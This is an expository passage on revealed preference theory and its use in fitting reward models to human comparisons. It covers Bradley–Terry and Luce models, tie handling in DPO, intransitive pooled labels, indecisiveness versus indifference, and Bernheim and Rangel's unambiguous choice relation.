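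| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| a, e | e |
| e, f | f |
| a, b, d | d |
| a, d, e | a |
| b, d, e | b |
| b, e, f | e |

Earlier tests would pass these choices. The ranking a, d, e, b, f fits them if, on each menu, the person examined only her pick and whatever she ranks below it. No two of the six menus contradict this account. The trouble comes from the unobserved menu {b, d}:

1. She picks a from {a, d, e}, but e once d is gone. She must have examined d, since removing an overlooked option would have changed nothing, so she prefers a to d.
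2. By the same reasoning, she picks e from {b, e, f} but f once b is gone, so she prefers e to b.
3. She picks d from {a, b, d} although she prefers a, so she overlooked a. Without a she would examine the same options and pick d from {b, d}.
4. She picks b from {b, d, e} although she prefers e, so she overlooked e. Without e she would pick b from {b, d}.

She can't do both, so no one who chooses as the theory describes could have made these six choices.

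Correct tests can be hard to carry out. De Clippel and Rozen show that for some theories the observer can use much the same list-building method as for the strong axiom. But testing limited attention is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works for every data set. Testing shortlisting, a two-step procedure like the one the holiday traveller used, is also NP-hard. Both theories become easy to test if the data include the right menus. For shortlisting, the observer needs every pair, and every triple for which the choices from its pairs form a cycle. For limited attention, he needs the menu of options common to any two menus that together violate WARP. In the example, {a, b, d} and {b, d, e} violate WARP, so he needs {b, d}, the menu on which the theory breaks down.

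## What does each relation become inside a reward model?

To fit a reward model, an observer has to turn every comparison into a condition on two rewards. If he reads a pick of x over y weakly, as x R y, the condition is r(x) ≥ r(y), where r(x) is the reward of x. If he reads it strictly, as x P y, the condition is r(x) > r(y). The conditions differ only when the two rewards are equal, but that difference determines whether he can learn anything from the picks.

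### Constraints and margins

A reward function that gives every option the same value, such as zero, satisfies all the weak conditions whatever the person chose. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out this degenerate solution in 2000, in their work on inferring rewards from observed behaviour. It is the numerical version of indifference between all options, which fits any record of single picks. Training a chatbot on a constant reward would not favour any answer over another.

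The strict conditions rule out a constant reward, but there may be no reward that satisfies them all. For a finite set of options, such a reward exists exactly when P has no cycle. If there is no cycle, the observer can assign rewards from the bottom up in the list he built for the strong axiom, giving the last option a reward of 1, the one above it 2, and so on.

If he knows every option the woman at the canteen would accept from each menu, he can impose the weak conditions for R and the strict conditions for P together. A reward that meets all of these conditions exists if and only if her choices satisfy Richter's congruence axiom.

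Even a gap of a millionth satisfies a strict condition, so an algorithm that also minimizes the size of the rewards can bring them as close to a constant as it likes. Programmers therefore often require the gap between the chosen and rejected options, r(x) − r(y), to be at least some margin m. A common way to do this is the hinge loss, which is max(0, m − gap) for each pick. If m = 0, a constant reward has zero loss, as on the weak reading. If m = 1, the loss falls from 1 at a gap of zero to 0 once the gap reaches 1. The size of a positive margin matters only if the programmer also limits the size of the rewards or if some picks conflict. Otherwise, doubling every reward turns a solution for m = 1 into a solution for m = 2.

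*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates such constraints with a robot crossing a room that has a rug. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of three features: avoiding the rug, not getting it dirty and reaching the goal. A person compares two paths that both reach the goal and picks the one that goes around the rug. Her choice rules out the half of the possible weights that make walking on the rug attractive. It provides no evidence about the goal, since both paths end there. On the weak reading, the remaining possibilities include a weight of zero on every feature.

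### The Bradley–Terry loss

The Bradley–Terry model replaces these conditions with the assumption that a person picks x over y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The developer looks for the rewards that make the recorded picks most probable by minimising the sum of log(1 + e^(−gap)) over all the picks, where the gap is the reward of the option picked minus the reward of the other. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The probabilities depend only on these differences, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves them unchanged.

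| Gap in favour of the chosen option | Probability of the pick | Cost of one label |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.313 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.007 |

A constant reward is still possible, but its Bradley–Terry loss is 0.693 per label, and any gap in favour of the chosen option gives a lower loss. Each choice therefore pushes the rewards towards the strict reading. Unlike the hinge loss, the Bradley–Terry loss never reaches zero, so widening the gap always reduces it further. If all the labels comparing soup and salad favour soup, and no other labels connect the two, no finite gap fits best. In practice the gap stays finite because developers stop training or penalise large rewards, and because the same network has to score many other answers.

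When labels conflict, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a finite reward gap, which depends on how often people pick each option. If they pick soup over salad in seven labels out of ten, the best gap gives soup a probability of 0.7, so it is log(7/3) = 0.85. The gap is zero for five picks out of ten and 6.9 for 999 out of 1,000. Neither revealed preference relation depends on these frequencies. After a single reversal, soup P salad and salad P soup both hold, so the strict conditions contradict each other and the weak ones make the rewards equal.

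The gap therefore measures how consistently people pick soup, which need not match how much they like it. It grows without limit if everyone finds soup slightly better and nobody ever makes a mistake, but it stays small if people like soup far better yet often click on the wrong dish.

Suppose there are more than two options, each with its own score, and a chain of picks leads from x to y. The reward gap between them that minimizes the loss is finite exactly when another chain leads back from y to x. If none does, lowering the rewards of y and of everything a chain from y reaches widens some gaps between picked and rejected options and narrows none. With unlimited training, the gap between two options therefore keeps growing if chains of picks run only one way between them. In the three-pair canteen cycle, with one label per pair, the best reward is the same for all three options, as on the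 weak reading.

### Picks from larger menus

In 1959 the American psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule that covers menus of any size. The probability of picking x from menu A is

e^r(x) / Σ e^r(y), with the sum over every y in A.

For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose soup has a reward of 1, and salad and the sandwich each have a reward of 0. The woman takes soup with probability 73% when salad is the only alternative, and 58% when all three dishes are available. In both cases she is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to take soup as salad, because under Luce's rule the ratio between two options doesn't depend on what else is on the menu.

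This requirement constrains choice frequencies roughly as WARP constrains choices, and it can fail for the same reasons. In the earlier example, the woman would take either soup or salad when offered only those two, but only soup when the sandwich was added. If we treat her tie as an even chance of taking either dish, Luce's rule requires the two to have equal rewards and so predicts that she is as likely to take salad as soup when all three are offered. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for engineers, lists as a limitation of Bradley–Terry rewards that an answer keeps the same reward whatever alternatives the labeller had.

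Duplicate options cause another well-known problem. If soup and salad have equal rewards, Luce's rule gives each a one-half probability of being chosen. If the canteen adds a second, identical bowl of soup, the rule gives each of the three options a probability of one third, although a second bowl of soup is no reason to choose salad less often.

Labellers sometimes rank several answers instead of picking one. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of picks in which the labeller picks the best answer by Luce's rule, then the best of the rest, until one is left. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) notes that such models are widespread in training language models on human rankings. If three answers have equal rewards, each ranking has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

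### Other behaviour as choice

Jeon and colleagues' reward-rational choice framework extends Luce's rule to behaviour that doesn't look like a choice from a menu. The observer has to specify the menu of things the person could have done and a "grounding", which translates each of them into robot behaviour.

| What the person does | Menu | What the options stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two robot movements | The two movements | The same two movements |
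| Demonstrates a movement | Every movement she could have shown | Those movements |
| Switches the robot off | Switch it off, or do nothing | The robot stays where it is, or carries on |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction she might have given | The movements that fit each instruction |

The person picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × reward), where β measures how reliably she picks the best one. At β = 0 she picks at random, so her choices contain no information about her reward. In the limit as β goes to infinity, she picks only options with the highest reward, and Jeon and colleagues turn her choice into the constraint that the chosen option's reward is at least as high as every other option's. This is the weak relation again, so a reward function that gives every option the same reward still satisfies it.

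The probabilities in this limit contain a little more information than the constraints. If two options are tied for best, a person with unlimited β still picks each half the time. A reward that ranks her pick strictly above the other option gives that pick a probability of 1, while a constant reward gives it 1/2. After ten picks from ten different pairs, the record is 1,024 times as probable under a reward that ranks every pick strictly above its alternative as under a constant reward. An observer who keeps only the constraints loses this evidence against a constant reward.

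For finite β, Jeon and colleagues derive the rule by assuming only that the person's choices come within some distance of the best reward on average, then taking the most random behaviour that meets this condition. They call such a person satisficing, but this differs from Simon's use of the word because the formula does not include the order in which she examines the options.

The menus in the table are partly guesses, because nobody shows a demonstrator all the movements she could have made. Jeon and colleagues warn that the observer may infer a worse reward if he gets this implicit menu wrong. For example, if she moved the robot's arm around a vase because she couldn't lift it over, he shouldn't conclude that she preferred to go around.

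Even with the correct menu, a person's choices can conflict with what they would want on reflection. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) studies Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation, in which someone might eat cake whenever the counter has it but prefer a counter without cake. An observer who treats her as rational and ignores temptation can't recover the preferences she had beforehand. Her choices between whole menus can reveal those preferences if she anticipates her own temptation.

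### Recording ties

A labeller who finds two answers equally good has no way to express this in the plain Bradley–Terry model. If she must pick one, training on her choice pushes the two answers' rewards apart. If she can report a tie, the developer has to decide what to do with it. For chatbot rankings, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) describes two options within the Bradley–Terry model, giving ties their own weight or dropping them.

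P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added ties to the model itself in 1967. They supposed that a judge perceives the gap between two options with some noise and declares a tie if the difference she perceives is below a threshold α. If g is the gap r(x) − r(y), then:

- she picks x with probability σ(g − α);
- she picks y with probability σ(−g − α);
- she declares a tie with the remaining probability, 1 − σ(g − α) − σ(−g − α).

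If α = 0, there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. If α = log 3, she declares a tie half the time when the rewards are equal. With the same α, when x's reward is 2 higher than y's, she picks x 71% of the time, declares a tie 25% of the time and picks y 4% of the time.

The threshold makes a pick stronger evidence of a strict preference, since the labeller could have declared a tie. With α = log 3, the loss for a pick at a zero reward gap is log 4 = 1.39, twice what it is without the threshold, so the threshold works like a margin. The loss for a tie is lowest at a zero gap, so training on ties pulls the two rewards together. The model still allows some ties between options with different rewards, and it interprets a tie the same way whether the labeller finds two answers equal or can't compare them.

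Suppose labellers pick x over y seven times and declare three ties. If a developer drops the ties, all seven remaining picks favour x, and no finite reward gap fits them best. If the developer counts each tie as half a pick for each option, the score is 8.5 to 1.5 and the best-fitting gap is 1.73. Under Rao and Kupper's model with α = log 3, the gap is 2.01.

Roger Davidson's 1970 alternative makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. This keeps the ratio between the win probabilities at e^g, as Luce's rule requires, whereas Rao and Kupper's model changes that ratio.

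Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested both models on language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of answers without fitting a separate reward model. It treats an answer's reward as a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability when training began, and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to those rewards.

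Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst as a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation labelled as the winner, made the translations worse. Labelling the same pairs as ties and using either tie model gave about the same quality as clear pairs alone, and the trained model stayed closer to its starting point. They found a similar pattern for summaries.

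In one setting, a model trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs gave new tied pairs an average reward gap of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2. It strongly favoured one of two nearly equal translations, sometimes the first and sometimes the second. Training on both clear and tied pairs with Rao and Kupper's model brought the average to 0.0 and the standard deviation to 1.3. When Chen and colleagues used the gaps to classify new pairs, the tie model recognised 72% of the ties, compared with 33% for the ordinary model, but it recognised fewer of the clear preferences (75% compared with 87%). An automatic score determined which pairs were ties, so the experiment is better evidence of how the losses treat similar answers than of what people mean when they report a tie.

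More recently, *Reward Lightning* (2026) trained a reward model for generated video with a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that allows ties, because the standard version often assigned large reward gaps to tied pairs. But the ties people report may carry less information about the answers than a tie model assumes. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that draws made up 30–40% of votes in public chatbot comparisons, and that ignoring them when updating ratings made predictions 1–3% more accurate. Draws were also more common for very easy and highly objective questions.

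### When a reward can reproduce the frequencies

When many labels exist for each pair, the developer can ask whether any reward reproduces all the frequencies. Let p(x, y) be the proportion of labels in which people pick x over y, and let w(x, y) = log(p(x, y) / (1 − p(x, y))) be the log-odds. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, w(x, y) = r(x) − r(y). Around any three options, every reward then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

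w(x, y) + w(y, z) + w(z, x) = 0.

This cycle-sum condition is also sufficient if it holds for every three options and people have compared every pair. The developer picks any option o, gives it a reward of zero and sets r(x) = w(x, o). Since w(o, y) = −w(y, o), the condition gives w(x, y) = w(x, o) − w(y, o) = r(x) − r(y). If some pairs are missing, the log-odds must sum to zero around every cycle of observed pairs, including cycles of more than three options.

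The condition is much stronger than the absence of cycles in P. Suppose people pick soup over salad, salad over the sandwich and soup over the sandwich, each 70% of the time. The majority choices form a ranking with no cycle. But the first two log-odds add up to 1.69, so the condition requires people to pick soup over the sandwich 84% of the time, not 70%. The best-fitting reward predicts 64%, 64% and 76% for the three pairs, in the same order.

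Such a compromise can reverse a majority preference. Suppose people pick soup over salad 51% of the time and over the sandwich 55% of the time, but pick salad over the sandwich 95% of the time. Soup wins both its comparisons, so an observer who treats majority picks as strict preferences ranks it first. But when every pair has the same number of labels, the Bradley–Terry loss ranks options by their average win rate, so salad gets the highest reward with 72%, ahead of soup with 53% and the sandwich with 25%. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, note that this ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points for each position on a ballot.

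### Labels pooled from several people

Frequencies can violate the condition even if every labeller is consistent. Suppose three labellers rank three answers from best to worst, the first as x, y, z, the second as y, z, x and the third as z, x, y. Two of the three then prefer x to y, two prefer y to z and two prefer z to x. The log-odds for each pair are log 2, so they sum to 3 log 2 ≈ 2.08 instead of zero.

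Dong and colleagues use these three 2/3 majorities to show that the result also depends on which features of an answer the reward model can use. In their example, answer x has only the first of two features, y has only the second, and z has both. A model that can use both features can give each answer its own reward, but no three rewards fit the majorities. A model that can use only the first feature can't distinguish x from z, so it gives them the same reward and predicts an even split where people are split two to one.

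They divide the model's excess loss into two parts. (The excess loss is the amount by which its average cost per label exceeds the cost of predicting every frequency correctly.)

- The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as identical. It is the loss from replacing each true frequency with the average over all the pairs that the model can't tell apart.
- The agreement cost comes from the averaged frequencies themselves, when no reward can reproduce them.

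In the example, the best reward is constant whether the model has one feature or both, and the excess loss is 0.057 per comparison of two different answers. With one feature, this is all embedding loss, because the averaged frequencies are all one half and a constant reward fits them. Adding the second feature makes it all agreement cost without reducing it.

Their main theorem puts a lower bound on the excess loss, for rewards whose gaps are not too extreme:

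excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2)P̄.

Here e is the mean squared error in the frequencies caused by treating answers as identical. P̄ is the probability that three randomly drawn answers form a cycle in which every majority is at least 1/2 + δ, weighted by the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the three pairs, and ℓ = log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). In the example with both features, δ = 1/6, ℓ = log 2 and e = 0. The bound is correct but loose here, at 0.012 compared with an actual excess loss of 0.038. The actual loss is lower than 0.057 because the theorem assumes answers are drawn independently, so an answer is sometimes compared with itself.

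Dong and colleagues then measured both parts on synthetic data and three sets of human preferences: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of kinds of sushi) and MT-Bench (judgements of chatbot conversations). They represented each joke, sushi type or answer with features from a pretrained text encoder and varied the number of features. On all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added features. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number, which they take as evidence that richer features can make a reward model worse.

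Their analysis explains the two opposite trends, but not why the total should rise. If a new feature only adds distinctions, every reward that was possible before is still possible, so the best achievable total can't increase. The agreement cost of the best reward can rise by no more than the embedding loss falls. A rise in the total must therefore come from something else, such as training that stops short of the best reward, limits on the size of the gaps, or features that don't preserve all the earlier distinctions.

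Dong and colleagues also consider training in rounds, in which a developer fits a reward, makes high-scoring answers more common and collects preferences over the new mix. The mix stops changing only when all the remaining answers have the same reward, since otherwise the next round would favour some over others. They treat this constant reward as a failure because it no longer ranks anything. It may be harmless if the remaining answers are equally good, but the loss also gives a constant reward for three answers in a cycle, where two-thirds of people would swap each answer for the next.

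## Can choices separate indifference from inability to compare?

A reward model gives every answer a number, so it must either rank two answers or score them equally, but a person may do neither. Suppose the woman at the canteen would take either soup or salad. She may value them equally, or she may find soup more warming and salad healthier and be unable to weigh warmth against health. Choice theorists call the second case indecisiveness. In both cases, she has no strict preference between the dishes.

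The weak relation R doesn't distinguish indifference from inability to compare. If a person would take either dish, the observer records both x R y and y R x, whether she is indifferent or can't compare them. Danan, in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that a pick from a pair reveals a weak preference only if the person's preferences are complete. An indecisive person who has to choose may pick soup without thinking it at least as good as salad, so her pick shows only that she doesn't think salad is better.

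### Greatest and maximal options

An option is greatest in a menu if it is at least as good as everything there, and maximal if nothing there is strictly better. Every greatest option is maximal, but Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, note that the reverse can fail. If a person can't compare soup with salad, both are maximal in the menu {soup, salad} and neither is greatest. The two notions agree on every menu only when her preferences are complete, meaning that she can compare every pair of options. In that case, if no option is strictly better than a given one, that one must be at least as good as all the others.

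Someone with gaps in her preferences might take any maximal option (undominated choice), or she might choose only when the menu has a greatest option and otherwise put off the decision (dominant choice). *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) repeats a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and left with neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop.

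Dominant choice makes indifference easy to tell apart from inability to compare. Someone who values two options equally will take either of them, while someone who can't compare them takes neither. Undominated choice makes the two cases harder to tell apart, because the person accepts both options either way.

### Eliaz and Ok's weaker axiom

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that choices can nevertheless distinguish the two. They start by weakening WARP to the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority, which is the first of Bandyopadhyay and Sengupta's two weaker axioms in another form:

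if y ∈ A and y R x for all x ∈ C(A), then y ∈ C(A).

WARP requires her to choose y if y R x holds for even one option x that she chooses. On a full domain, the weaker axiom holds exactly when she chooses the maximal options of some transitive, possibly incomplete preference relation.

To find that relation, let x ≻ y mean that she never chooses y when x is available.

1. If she rejects y from a menu, the axiom implies that she chose some x there for which y R x is false, so x ≻ y.
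2. If she chooses y from a menu, then y R x for everything on it, so nothing there beats y. Her choices are therefore exactly the maximal options.
3. The relation is transitive. If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, she can choose only x from {x, y, z}. She rejects z, and x is the only chosen option that can account for it, so x ≻ z.

Conversely, in a finite menu every non-maximal option loses to at least one maximal option, so anyone who chooses this way satisfies the axiom. Lombardi (2007), in *What Kind of Preference Maximization Does the Weak Axiom of Revealed Non-inferiority*, calls such choices "weak justified": no available option beats a chosen one, and every rejected option loses to at least one chosen option.

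The relation ≻ leaves some pairs unranked, and choices from other menus help show whether the person is indifferent between the two options or unable to compare them. If preferences are transitive, two equally good options must rank the same way against every third option. The traveller who would accept either Korea or Amsterdam can't value them equally, because she prefers Amsterdam to Brussels but doesn't prefer Korea to Brussels.

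Evidence of indifference is weaker. If the woman accepts all three dishes whenever she sees them, she may find them equally good or be unable to compare any of them. Eliaz and Ok settle such cases by assuming that preferences are "regular", meaning that for any two options a person can't compare, there is a third that she ranks strictly against one of them but can't compare with the other. On this assumption, options that fare alike against everything are tied. But as *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* stresses, any undominated choices that fit a relation with ties also fit one in which every tie is an inability to compare, so these choices can show that someone is indecisive but not that she is indifferent.

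### The small-improvement test

The traveller's choices have the form of a test that philosophers call the small-improvement argument. Let x be soup, y salad and x+ soup with a free bread roll. The woman chooses as follows:

- from soup and salad, she would take either;
- from the two soups, she takes the one with the roll;
- from the soup with the roll and the salad, she would still take either.

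If she valued soup and salad equally, anything better than the soup would also be better than the salad, so adding a roll to the soup would make her prefer it to the salad. It doesn't, so she must be indecisive between soup and salad if her preferences are transitive.

That condition matters because she might instead fail to notice small differences, like the coffee drinker with the grains of sugar. Suppose the soup is worth 0 to her, the salad 0.6 and the soup with a roll 1.2, and she notices only differences greater than 1. She will make all three choices above, even though her utility ranks every dish. Ok and Tserenjigmid trace such models to Luce's 1956 work.

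A second improvement can separate the two explanations. Add a dessert that she also notices. The soup with both extras is now worth more than two thresholds above the plain soup, while the salad is at most one threshold above it, so a person whose only difficulty is noticing differences must pick the soup. An indecisive person may still be willing to take either. (She needn't be, since a large enough improvement can settle a hard comparison.)

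van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. They conclude that the arguments need not show any problem for rational choice, and arguably show one only if the underlying relation is complete. An incomplete relation can still be transitive and leave the woman something maximal to choose. A complete relation that fits her choices has to give up the transitivity of ties.

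### Experiments that let people defer

Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested whether people choose more consistently when they aren't forced to choose. In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, participants saw all 26 menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. One group had to pick a headset each time, while the other could select "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the researchers drew one menu for each participant, who made a final choice from it. One participant in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had deferred at that menu lost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Winners who switched from one headset to another lost £4 or £6.

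About a third of the people who could defer did so at least once, and those who did deferred at nearly half their menus. The table gives the percentage of each group whose picks satisfied WARP. The most and least indecisive thirds are based on a personality questionnaire.

| Participants | Had to choose | Could defer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 57% | 71% |
| Least indecisive third | 70% | 72% |
| Most indecisive third | 47% | 78% |

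Being forced to choose affected indecisive people a lot and decisive people only a little. Part of the overall gap arises because people who defer have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. Someone choosing at random would pass the consistency test about 10% of the time on the menus where members of the second group made a choice, and almost never on all 26. Subtracting these rates reduces the gap from 14 percentage points to 4. A model of dominant choice with incomplete preferences explained the behaviour of 81% of the deferring participants better than ordinary maximisation did, but it fitted only 30% of them perfectly.

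The gift-card experiment in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* found many ties among people who had to choose. Another group of 135 could either select options in the same way or pay 30p to defer. Perfectly consistent choices were rare, but more common among those who could defer (13%, compared with 4%). According to the 2026 summary of the experiment, utility maximisation best explained the choices of 33% of all participants, and a model with incomplete preferences best explained those of 22%. Neither kind of model explained the choices of the remaining 45% well.

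In *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, Bouacida looks for ties by letting participants choose several options. They receive a small payment for each option they choose, and the experimenter then draws one of those options at random as the reward. Someone who finds two options equally good gains by choosing both, while someone who clearly prefers one would risk drawing the other. A larger payment may tempt people to add slightly worse options, so the method sometimes gives only upper and lower limits on the set of options they find best.

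In *Eliciting Choice Correspondences A General Method and an Experimental Implementation*, participants chose two or more options 60% of the time, and only 3% of them always chose a single option. Complete and transitive preferences could account for 46% of the observed choices, and allowing for incomplete preferences did not raise that share. Bouacida concludes that indifference is widespread. These results are some evidence against indecisiveness in those tasks, though a person who can't compare two options also has a reason to choose both and collect the payments.

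### What a tie label means

A labeller who has to pick one of two chatbot answers produces a strict comparison even when she can't compare them. Suppose labellers split evenly between a blunt but thorough answer and a kind but brief one. A developer then corrects a small slip in the thorough answer. 90% of labellers prefer the corrected version to the original, but they still split evenly between the corrected version and the kind answer. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward puts the kind answer halfway between the two thorough ones. It predicts that 64% of labellers will pick the corrected answer over the kind one and 64% will pick the kind one over the original, although labellers split evenly on both pairs.

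Adding a tie button helps only if labellers press it to report equal value. If the form has no "cannot compare" button, an indecisive labeller may press "tie" as the closest option. In the gift-card experiment, people who couldn't defer chose everything on the menu 8.5% of the time, compared with 6.9% for those who could. The difference hints that some people who couldn't defer used "all of these" to mean "I can't decide".

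If two answers are really tied, the developer can conclude that any improvement to one makes it better than the other. He can't conclude this from a "cannot compare" label. If he treats that label as a tie and trains the two rewards to be equal, correcting a small mistake in one answer will give it the higher reward, even though the labeller didn't decide between thoroughness and kindness.

Leaving such pairs out of the training data avoids that mistake, but the reward model will still score both answers. *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* (Burone and Decancq, 2026) makes a similar point about measuring well-being, that any procedure that produces a complete ranking has to make a substantive choice about how to resolve incomparability. A developer who keeps the "cannot compare" labels can at least see which pairs the reward model is scoring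 even though labellers said they could not compare them.

Some of these gaps may close with time. Amartya Sen distinguished "tentative" incompleteness, which can come from limited information, from "assertive" incompleteness, which comes from unresolved conflicts between values. Costa-Gomes and colleagues recommend that surveys offer an "I don't know" option and let respondents return to the question after more thought. Their participants were choosing headsets, so we don't yet know whether the advice improves labels for chatbot answers.

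### Deferral and effort

People might defer simply to avoid thinking, and deferring cost them little. In the second headset experiment, one participant in four won and only one of 26 menus counted, so a single deferral cost about half a penny on average. Some deferrals also involve no comparison. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded 58 people from the first experiment because they had deferred when the menu contained only one headset, although the main result also holds with them included.

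But if effort were the main reason for deferring, people should defer more often from larger menus, which take longer to examine, and towards the end of the session, when they are tired. In the headset experiments, neither the size of a menu nor its place in the sequence noticeably affected deferral. With the gift cards, deferral became rarer as menus grew, from 12% for two options to 4% for four. Deferring from a menu of four also took longer than picking an option, 13 seconds on average compared with 9, and participants often had to scroll down to find the button for deferring.

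Effort is therefore unlikely to explain most of the deferrals, but this doesn't show that incomplete preferences caused them, as Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge. People may also defer because they want more information or like none of the options. Labellers paid by the task would have a stronger reason than these participants to press whichever button is quickest. A developer can check for this by including some pairs in which one answer is a copy of the other with an obvious error added. A labeller who presses "cannot compare" on these pairs is probably not reading, since even someone who can't weigh thoroughness against kindness should still pick the answer without the error.

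## Is it safer to trust only choices that are never reversed?

If a woman chooses soup over salad from one menu and salad over soup from another, an observer who uses P keeps both comparisons, and one who uses R records a tie. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes keeping neither comparison. Its aim is to let a planner rank options for someone whose choices are inconsistent without first explaining the inconsistency. The planner ranks two options only if the person never reverses the choice between them, and leaves the other pairs unranked.

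They replace P with the unambiguous choice relation, P*, and R with a weak counterpart, R′:

- x P* y if she never chooses y from a menu that contains x.
- x R′ y if, on every menu that contains both, she chooses y only when she also chooses x.

On a full domain, P* is the asymmetric part of R. If x P* y, then y R x is false, so she must choose x from the pair {x, y}. P* is therefore contained in P, and the two are equal if her choices satisfy WARP.

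R′ is harder to satisfy than R, because a single menu from which she takes y and rejects x makes x R′ y false. When she picks exactly one option from every menu, R′ and P* agree on every pair of different options.

Bernheim and Rangel apply the same test to a person's circumstances, such as when she chooses or how the options are presented. The test requires that she never choose y over x in any of them. A developer could follow this rule by showing labellers each pair of chatbot answers in both orders and keeping only the comparisons where they pick the same answer both times.

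### A decoy on the menu

Suppose the canteen sells soup (x), a large salad (y) and a small salad (d), all at the same price. The small salad is a decoy. Few people would want it when the large one costs the same, but it can make the large one look like a bargain.

| Menu | She takes |
|---|---|
| soup, large salad | soup |
| soup, large salad, small salad | large salad |
| soup, small salad | soup |
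| large salad, small salad | large salad |

P is inconsistent here, since her choice from the first menu ranks soup above the large salad and her choice from the second ranks it below. P* ranks both above the small salad, which she never takes, but doesn't rank them against each other.

R ranks soup and the large salad equally, whereas P* leaves open how they compare. She may like soup much better but have been swayed by the decoy, or she may like the large salad better but notice how large it is only when the small one is beside it.

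### Why P* has no cycles on a full domain

A planner could not use P* if it ranked soup above salad, salad above the sandwich and the sandwich above soup. On a full domain this can't happen, however erratic her choices are:

1. Suppose x₁ P* x₂, x₂ P* x₃ and so on, until xₙ P* x₁. Take the menu {x₁, …, xₙ}.
2. Every option on it appears together with one that beats it in P*, so she chooses none of them.
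3. But she chooses something from every menu, so there is no such cycle.

Bernheim and Rangel prove a stronger version, which rules out even cycles that contain R′ comparisons, as long as at least one link is in P*. The option ranked lower in that link can't be chosen from a menu of all the options in the cycle. The next option can be chosen only if that one is too, so it is also ruled out, and so on around the cycle until there is nothing left to choose. Such a cycle therefore can't exist, and a planner who reads R′ as "at least as good" and P* as "better" is safe from a money pump.

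The proof needs one menu that contains every member of the cycle. If the observer has seen only the three canteen pairs that form a cycle, all three comparisons are in P*. Bernheim and Rangel add the missing menu to this example. Suppose she chooses soup when all three dishes are available. She has now chosen soup when she could have had the sandwich, and the sandwich when she could have had soup, so P* no longer ranks those two and the cycle is gone. P* is now acyclic but not transitive, because it ranks soup above salad and salad above the sandwich, but not soup above the sandwich.

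Missing menus cause a second problem. Suppose the observer has seen soup and salad together only once, on a menu from which she took the sandwich. She has never chosen either one when the other was available, so the definition puts each above the other. He can prevent this by also requiring that she chose x from at least one menu containing y, which amounts to using the asymmetric part of R. This requirement doesn't remove cycles among her choices from two-item menus.

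When a reward-learning data set has only one label per pair, no labeller can reverse a pick, so P* equals P, including any cycles. P* is more cautious than P only when the developer collects repeated labels or uses larger menus.

### The most that choices can support without contradiction

Bernheim and Rangel's main argument for P* is that it ranks as many pairs of options as a planner can strictly rank without ever overruling the person choosing. A ranking overrules her if it puts one option above another that she chose when both were on the menu. P* never does this, by definition. If another relation put x above y and P* did not, she must have chosen y from some menu containing x, so that relation would overrule her choice.

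An option can still be acceptable under P* even if the person passed it over. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever the shop has only one other flavour, but buys nothing when it has thirty. Because his choice reverses, P* doesn't rank strawberry jam against buying nothing. One could argue that buying nothing was best for him in the shop with thirty flavours because he chose it, or that strawberry was best and the thirty flavours overwhelmed him, and his choices fit both accounts.

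### How much P* leaves unranked

A single reversal removes a comparison from P*, however many choices support it. Suppose a labeller always prefers one answer to another but clicks the wrong button 2% of the time. She has a 67% chance of making no mistakes over 20 labels and a 13% chance over 100. After 98 correct clicks and two mistakes, P* does not rank the pair, while the best-fitting Bradley–Terry gap is 3.9 in favour of the answer she prefers. Rubinstein and Salant (2012) object in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets* that P* typically ranks few pairs, and fewer still as the data grow.

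Bernheim and Rangel reply that P* gives little information only when the conflicts are serious. They prove that if all of a person's choices are close enough to those that would maximise some continuous utility function, P* is close to that function's ranking. The result applies to people whose errors are small, such as a shopper who settles for something slightly worse than the best. The labeller above falls outside it because their errors, though rare, may be large.

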